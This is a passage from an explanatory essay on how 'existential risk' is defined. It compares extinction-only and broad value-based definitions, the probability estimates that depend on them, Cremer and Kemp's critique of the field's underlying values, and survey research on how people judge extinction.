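The simplest argument for the narrow reading is that it matches the ordinary meaning of the words. If most people take "existential risk" to mean everyone dying, they will misunderstand experts who mean something else, however carefully those experts define the term.

This is a good argument against surprising people, but ordinary usage is looser than it assumes. Willis and colleagues mention that Lloyd Austin called climate change an existential threat when he was US defense secretary, and he may not have been predicting human extinction. In remarks that CJR reprinted, John Mecklin, editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argued that unless people attend to existential issues first, "there won't be a civilization" in which the other issues can play out. Ordinary speakers seem to mean something like the end of us or of our way of life.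 That fits extinction and collapse well, but not a comfortable world in which technology has stopped advancing, which Bostrom also counts as existential.

The narrow reading also has a clearer boundary. Cotton-Barratt and Ord ultimately reject it as a definition, but grant that extinction is "a natural division and is easy to understand". People can apply it without comparing possible futures. Greaves notes that definitions based on extinction are the only ones so far proposed that are purely descriptive, meaning that people can apply them without first deciding what is good or bad. Someone who thinks other animals would be better off without us can agree with someone who dreads human extinction about how likely it is. For a related reason, *Democratising Risk*, a critique of the field, recommends separating the study of extinction from its ethics.

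Cotton-Barratt and Ord, who defend the broad concept, concede part of the case. They advise saying "extinction risk" where that term will do, because much of the time all the definitions agree about whether something is an existential risk. An asteroid big enough to kill everyone, for example, qualifies under any of them, so the simpler term is just as accurate. But their advice is about when to use a different term, and it doesn't change what "existential risk" means.

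In a footnote, Greaves goes a little further and says she has "some sympathy" with the complaint that many of the broad cases are not obviously about the existence of anything. One could reply that they concern the existence of a flourishing future, but she doesn't rely on that reply. If the complaint succeeds, it shows only that the broad concept is badly named. Greaves thinks it should ideally have another name, but she keeps "existential" for continuity with what others have written.

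In 2019 the philosopher Émile Torres proposed fitting the definition to the audience as a compromise. After comparing five definitions, Torres tentatively suggested telling the public that existential risks are risks of human extinction or the collapse of civilization, and using a definition based on a significant loss of expected value, which might work better for establishing the subject as a serious academic field. The public definition matches what newspaper readers already seem to understand, and it is broader than extinction alone because it includes collapse.

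Using different definitions for different audiences can cause confusion, because the audiences are hard to keep apart. A journalist might take a probability calculated for one definition in an academic paper and report it to readers who have learned the other. Giving each definition its own name would make this less likely.

### What an extinction-only definition leaves unsettled

Greaves first considers the obvious definition of an existential catastrophe, the extinction of the human species, and finds two faults in it.

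One is timing. As in Bostrom's 2013 definition, the extinction has to be "premature", because humanity cannot outlast the universe.

The other fault is that the definition ignores successors. Like Bostrom and Ord, Greaves sees no catastrophe in *Homo sapiens* evolving into another species. She says the same of replacements that are not our descendants in the ordinary sense, such as artificial intelligence, provided that they have the intelligence and sentience that make humans matter. The definition also can't be limited to life "on Earth", because people might move to other planets and do well there. But it must exclude unrelated aliens, because their survival would not make up for the loss of everything that began here. Greaves therefore arrives at "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life".

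This definition is better, but it is no longer plain English. If machines replace humanity and build their own civilization, whether that counts as extinction under it depends on whether the machines are sentient, and there is no agreed test for sentience. Even knowing whether they are sentient might not settle how bad the outcome was. In another footnote, Greaves considers an AI that feels nothing itself but creates great numbers of beings who live good lives, and she says its takeover need not be a catastrophe even if humanity dies out.

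Congress avoided all this by writing "human extinction" without qualification. Taken literally, the statute covers the death of the last human billions of years from now and our slow evolution into something else. This breadth hardly matters to agencies that must report every ten years, but it does matter to a philosopher who wants to know what would be lost.

Greaves mainly objects that the definition, even when repaired, omits outcomes that may be about as bad as extinction. Besides a permanent totalitarian regime, she describes a nuclear war or pandemic that leaves a small population living at subsistence level, with advanced civilization never returning. She also describes extreme climate change that permanently reduces how many people the Earth can support without hastening extinction. Under the narrow reading, this last case is not an existential catastrophe, even though far fewer people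 would ever live.

As with the dictatorship examples, someone can accept this and still want a separate word for these outcomes. Greaves wants one concept for the whole group because many of the same technologies threaten both kinds of outcome and analysts worry about both. Her objection is decisive against the view that extinction is the only thing worth worrying about, but much weaker against someone who only wants to use words differently.

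### What the ambiguity does to the numbers

The confusion affects probability estimates most, because people can easily repeat a number without its definition. In the best-known estimate, from 2020, Ord put the total risk of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about one in six. He was using his own broad definition, so his figure, like Bostrom's 25 percent, covers more than extinction.

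Two years later the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked about different outcomes separately. It brought together experts on particular dangers, such as AI and nuclear war, and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting world events. They estimated the chance of a catastrophe, which meant an event that killed at least 10% of humanity within five years, and the chance of extinction, which meant a fall in the population to below 5,000. These were the median answers for the period up to 2100:

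| Group | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 9% | 1% |
| Experts | 20% | 6% |

The choice of outcome changes the superforecasters' answer by a factor of nine and the experts' by a factor of more than three. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, had earlier published a staff member's judgment that outright extinction was much less likely than some other global catastrophe for every danger the writer knew of, with the possible exception of advanced AI.

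Ord's one in six, or about 17%, can't be soundly compared with the experts' 20% or their 6%, because he and the tournament counted different outcomes. A plague that killed a billion people, after which the world recovered, would be a catastrophe in the tournament but would not count for Ord. He would count a bloodless and permanent dictatorship, which fits neither of the tournament's categories. His figure therefore doesn't have to lie between the other two, and subtracting one from another wouldn't show how likely he thought a dystopia was.

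Even the definition of "catastrophe" varies. A threshold of a tenth of humanity now means about 800 million deaths, roughly 80 times the 10 million that Bostrom and Ćirković thought sufficient for a global catastrophe. The tournament's definition of "extinction" could be met with several thousand people still alive, who might in principle rebuild.

All these figures are several years old, and AI has advanced a great deal since. But newer numbers in the press are often harder to interpret. In *Here's how AI could kill us all*, an article for the news site Axios, Scribner (2026) collected estimates of "p(doom)", insiders' shorthand for the probability that AI ends in disaster. The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy put it at 99.99%, Musk at around 20%, and Hinton, who called such numbers wild guesses, at 10% to 20%. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave 10% to 25% for a catastrophic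 outcome. Scribner warns that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society. He doesn't say which meaning each person had in mind, so readers can't tell from the list how far they disagree.

Scribner also reproduces results from an expert survey by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, which breaks the danger down by cause. The experts put the chance of catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030 at 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities and 12.8% for false information. Hardly anyone thinks false information is that likely to wipe out humanity by 2030, so "catastrophic" here must mean something far milder than extinction.

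A clearer estimate, with a specific event and deadline, circulated the same month. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reported an Anthropic safety researcher's view of the next ten years. The figure is at the lower end of Amodei's range, so a reader could easily think the two estimates agree, although Amodei's "catastrophic outcome" might leave billions of people alive.

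## The objection that the concept carries contestable values

Anyone who reads "existential risk" broadly needs a view about which futures are worth having. Some critics think the field's founders built their own view, which most people don't share, into a definition that sounds neutral. The fullest statement of this objection is *Democratising Risk*, which Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp wrote in 2021 and revised in 2024. Both worked in the field when they wrote it, Kemp at Cambridge and Cremer at Bostrom's institute in Oxford.

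### Three beliefs behind the definition

Cremer and Kemp call the field's dominant outlook the "techno-utopian approach" and trace it to three beliefs:

- Transhumanism is the view that it is worth exploring posthuman ways of living, in which people might have much longer and richer lives.
- Total utilitarianism is the view that the right action is the one that produces the most well-being in total, so creating happy people is a way of doing good.
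- Strong longtermism is the view that, in some situations at least, people ought to choose whatever they expect to be best for the far future.

They don't claim that every writer in the field holds all three beliefs, but the beliefs fit together, as estimates of the future population illustrate. One low estimate they cite is 10^16 future people, even if humanity never leaves the Earth. The eight billion people alive today are less than a millionth of that, so if every life counts equally, nearly all the loss in extinction would be lives that never begin. Estimates that include happy simulated minds spread through space go up to 10^58.

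Transhumanism is the easiest of the three to find in Bostrom's definitions. Even in 2013, when his classes of existential risk no longer mentioned posthumanity, he wrote that permanently ruling out a radical change in human biology "may itself constitute an existential catastrophe".

Utilitarianism is harder to find in Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition, which lets "value" mean whatever people care about, and that could include justice or beauty. Cremer and Kemp accept that this is more neutral in theory, but say that in practice writers still assume the same vision as before. The last chapter of Ord's book describes settling space at length and with admiration, and Ord counts a permanent return to life without farming as an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp complain that he never explains why humanity needs agriculture to fulfill its potential. In one respect they prefer Bostrom's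 transhumanism, because he states it openly and readers can reject it.

This is a reasonable complaint about Ord's examples, but his definition doesn't depend on them. Somebody who thinks that foragers live as well as anyone else can apply the same definition and conclude that a return to foraging would not be an existential catastrophe.

The definitions don't include strong longtermism, which is a view about what people should do. They only specify which events count as existential catastrophes. A person could agree that a permanent dictatorship would be an existential catastrophe and still think governments should spend most of their money on people alive now.

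### A billion years without progress

Cremer and Kemp's test case is a society that lives fairly and sustainably for the next billion years without major technological progress. In Bostrom's 2013 scheme this is "permanent stagnation", which counts as an existential catastrophe, just as extinction in a nuclear war does.

Bostrom described a similar scenario in 2002. In his version, a religious or ecological movement takes over the world, prevents revolt through surveillance or mind control, and permanently halts progress. He compared it to Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. Cremer and Kemp's version has no coercion, so its only fault is the missing technology.

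They say that Bostrom's definition makes the two outcomes "morally equivalent". That goes too far, because two events can both be existential catastrophes without being equally bad, just as two crimes can both be felonies. For a total utilitarian, however, they are nearly right. Suppose the stagnant society always has 10 billion members, who each live for 100 years. Over a billion years, that makes 10^17 people. Suppose also that without the stagnation, humanity would have had a one in a million chance of creating 10^58 happy lives. The expected number is 10^52, which is vastly more than 10^17. On these numbers, stagnation destroys almost exactly as much expected value as extinction does, so it easily qualifies under Greaves's formula.

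The same formula gives the opposite answer with other values. Someone might think that a fair society lasting a billion years would achieve 90% of everything worth achieving. On that view, settling into such a society could not be a catastrophe and might well be better than what we can now expect. The expected-value definition lets whoever applies it choose the values, but Bostrom's 2013 classes count stagnation as a catastrophe whatever the society is like.

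In the 2013 paper, Bostrom accepted that "existential risk" is partly an evaluative concept, like "democracy", but held that extinction and permanent stagnation are defined descriptively. He was partly right, because whether a society has come close to the greatest feasible productivity and control over nature is a question for engineers and economists. But choosing that level as the threshold is a value judgment. Setting the start of adulthood at 18 is likewise a value judgment, even though a person's age is a fact.

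A defender could say that technological maturity is a fair stand-in for many kinds of value because control over nature is useful for almost any aim. Such control is useful for many aims, but not for living simply or leaving most of nature alone.

The comparison with democracy doesn't help much either. People who argue about borderline democracies can usually agree on the clear cases. The billion-year society isn't a borderline case. It is clearly a catastrophe under Bostrom's scheme, but it looks like a success to many of his critics.

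### What counts as desirable

Bostrom had admitted part of this problem in 2002, writing that the word "desirable" made it hard to tell which posthuman worlds were shrieks. He thought some scenarios would count as shrieks on most reasonable views. In one, a person's mind is copied into a computer, makes itself vastly more intelligent, takes over the world and runs it to suit itself.

Even counting bangs, the sudden extinctions, as existential disasters requires the value judgment that being alive is no worse than not existing. Bostrom mentions the Greek myth in which Silenus tells King Midas that it is better not to exist. If Silenus were right, Bostrom says, everyone agreeing to stop having children would not be an existential disaster.

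Bostrom also considered the people alive today, many of whom very much want not to die and some of whom would like to become posthuman. If a "desirable" future has to include as many of them as possible, then a posthuman world that arrives after nearly all of them have died is a shriek. Without a breakthrough in extending life or preserving the dead, even a smooth transition eighty years from now would then be "a major existential risk". He said this raised a "profound axiological problem" (a problem about what is valuable) and didn't try to solve it.

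For a total utilitarian, a delay of eighty years hardly matters compared with a future of billions of years. The example is also awkward for Cremer and Kemp, who want the field to consult living people about what a good future would be. If those people mostly wanted to escape death, their answers could support rushing toward new technology, the opposite of the caution Cremer and Kemp recommend.

Ord suggests postponing such disagreements until humanity has reduced existential risk to a low level and can hold a "Long Reflection", a patient discussion of what its potential is. Cremer and Kemp object that people can't identify the threats to humanity's potential before they know what that potential is. They accept that hardly anyone wants to live through a nuclear winter, and that an asteroid strike could rule out many good futures at once, so people can agree on some threats in advance. Keeping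 every option open doesn't solve the problem for other threats, because nobody wants to keep the option of a dystopia, and deciding what counts as a dystopia requires a value judgment.

The disagreement also affects what people do about the risks. To a transhumanist, slowing technology may endanger humanity's potential, while others see the danger in speeding it up. In his paper "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", Bostrom argued that preventing certain catastrophes might require surveilling and policing everyone. Cremer and Kemp point out that an authoritarian state could take over such a system, so a measure against one existential risk might bring about another.

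Critics also complain that nobody has said how much potential has to be lost before an event counts as existential. Greaves partly answered this in 2023 with the fraction in her formula.

### How many people share these values

Cremer and Kemp think that few people hold all three beliefs. They cite a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the view that only outcomes make actions right or wrong. Total utilitarians are a small part of that group. They also cite a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, of whom 90% were men and the median age was in the early thirties.

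This evidence is thin, because philosophers aren't a representative sample of the public and an association's membership doesn't show how many people outside it agree. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that nobody knows how many people would accept transhumanist ideas if asked, and that an unpopular view may still be correct. They worry about the power of a field that is concentrated in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, gets much of its money from billionaires, and advises governments on risks that affect everyone.

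In his 2013 paper, Bostrom offers a reply of sorts by arguing that many ethical outlooks support avoiding existential catastrophe. For example, people may have a duty to pass on what earlier generations left them. Cremer and Kemp agree that many moral theories give reasons to prevent extinction, but the reasons differ. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, whom they cite, thinks extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and trauma it could cause, not because it would prevent future people from being born. Someone with her view has good reason to fear a plague, but no obvious reason to regret that a contented society never became posthuman.

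A thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit helps show how much the lost future matters to people. Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see a bigger difference between the first two, which differ by billions of deaths, but he saw a bigger difference between the last two, because only the third ends humanity's future.

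Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tried a version of this on 1,251 people in Britain, 855 in the United States, 196 Oxford students, and 71 people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. They replaced "peace" with "no catastrophe" and the nuclear war with an unspecified catastrophe, and lowered 99% to 80% to make recovery seem more plausible.

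Each participant saw one version of the outcomes and ranked them. Those who ranked no catastrophe first and extinction last, a large majority in most groups, then said which difference was greater. The table shows the percentage of these participants who chose the difference between 80% and 100%, and so found extinction uniquely bad.

| Version | Britain | United States | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
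|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras die, not humans | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| People become sterile but don't die | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Utopia follows unless humanity dies out | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The basic version supports Cremer and Kemp. People who work on or care most about existential risk gave very different answers from everyone else, even from students at the university where much of the field began. The zebra and sterility versions suggest one reason for the difference. More people paid attention to the loss of the species when they had fewer human deaths to think about, although the American result for sterility could be due to chance.

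The results of the utopia version support Bostrom and Ord. Most people in every group agreed with Parfit when told that survivors would eventually enjoy a long future "better than today in every conceivable way". Schubert and colleagues think that people neglect the long term unless something prompts them to consider it, and that they might come to see extinction as uniquely bad if they reflected more.

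That may be so, but the reminder also told people that humanity could recover after losing 80% of its members. In the basic version, somebody who doubted this could have thought that the future was already lost at 80%. The utopia is also far rosier than the future people expect. In a separate survey of 183 Americans, the average participant thought that the future would be only slightly better than the present. The average participant was also close to neutral on whether an extra happy person makes the world better, which suggests that total utilitarianism has limited appeal.

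The utopia described to participants has no war, crime or sadness, but it also has no posthumans. The experiment therefore shows that many people care about losing a good future, as the broad reading requires, but not that they care about technological maturity. Participants didn't judge the billion-year society or a permanent dictatorship, so the experiment can't show whether they would class either with extinction.

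More recent surveys suggest that strong longtermism isn't popular. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, had 251 Americans rank eight issues by importance. Reducing extinction risk came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. In another experiment, a short course in expected-value reasoning did not lead people to prioritize extinction more. But when the researchers asked 185 Americans about extinction on its own, 63% agreed that reducing the risk should be society's "very highest priority", so the answers depend heavily on how the question is asked.

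### Intelligence and other species

In *Calamity Theory*, Woods and Schuster also find utilitarianism and transhumanism in the field, but they approach it from literary studies and have different complaints. According to a summary by The Good Robot, a technology podcast, they object that the field values human intelligence above all other species and treats genocide as less important than mass extinction.

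Anyone who counts deaths will rank extinction above genocide, as Bostrom does. Schuster and Woods have a stronger case against a passage on disasters such as the world wars and the Black Death in his 2002 paper. He wrote that these were tragic for the people affected but, for humankind as a whole, "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". This measures a disaster by its permanent effects, so an atrocity from which humanity recovers counts for almost nothing. Bostrom did say that calling a risk "endurable" doesn't make it acceptable.

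Schuster and Woods would need to answer Greaves's argument about intelligence. She thinks humans have a greater capacity for well-being than most other animals, and that only humans have the intelligence to develop technology, raise living standards and perhaps settle other planets. In a passage quoted in *Are existential risks just about humanity*, Ord says that his focus on humanity isn't meant to exclude the value of the environment or other animals.

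In these replies, intelligence matters mainly for what it can bring about. But it can also bring about harm, and Greaves notes that some people think our early extinction would be good overall because of what we do to other species.

In *Calamity Theory*, Schuster and Woods prefer to start from care for people in "concrete situations of suffering", such as racism and economic oppression. They argue that cooperation and ordinary technology helped people through COVID-19, and they see "no obligation to prioritize transhuman transcendence". This is mostly an argument about priorities, so someone could accept it and still want a term for a disaster that permanently ruins the future.

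### Separating the risks from the ethics

As a remedy, Cremer and Kemp propose dividing the field into four subjects. Two are mainly scientific. One covers how likely global catastrophes are and what contributes to them, and the other covers the same questions for human extinction. The remaining two are mainly philosophical. "Extinction ethics" would ask how good or bad extinction would be, and "existential ethics" would ask the same about different forms of society, including which ones count as dystopias. As a first step, they suggest listing dystopias that most moral theories would reject, which should be easier than agreeing on humanity's potential.

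Dividing the work in this way would let people estimate the chance of extinction without first agreeing on what would make the future good. The science would still depend on values, as Cremer and Kemp acknowledge, because somebody has to decide which outcomes are worth studying. Greaves proposes something similar but keeps the broad concept. She would leave "existential catastrophe" evaluative and use it to pick out particular events, such as a lock-in involving AI, that scientists could then study in more neutral terms.

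The other option is to make the definition itself descriptive. So far, this has meant basing it on extinction, as the US statute does. Greaves's own extinction-based version includes the word "premature", which is descriptive only if someone specifies the baseline for judging extinction premature, such as the physical limits on survival.

She doubts that a descriptive definition would do much to help people who disagree about values. With an evaluative definition, they may agree that an existential catastrophe is terrible but disagree about which events qualify. A descriptive definition would let them agree about which events qualify, but they could still disagree about how bad those events are. She doesn't think either disagreement is clearly easier to discuss.

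How bad extinction would be depends partly on population ethics, the study of how to value outcomes in which different people exist. If the goodness of the world is the sum of everyone's well-being, early extinction is an enormous loss, provided that future lives would mostly be good. "Person-affecting" views hold, roughly, that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. On these views, it is much less clear that failing to create future people is a loss. Someone who gives far more weight to suffering than to happiness may also not think extinction is bad.

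Ordinary people also disagree about whether human extinction would be bad. In three samples from the United States and China, Coleman and colleagues found that 66% to 70% of people thought it would be bad if humanity died out within about a century, 21% to 27% thought it would be neither good nor bad, and the rest thought it would be good.
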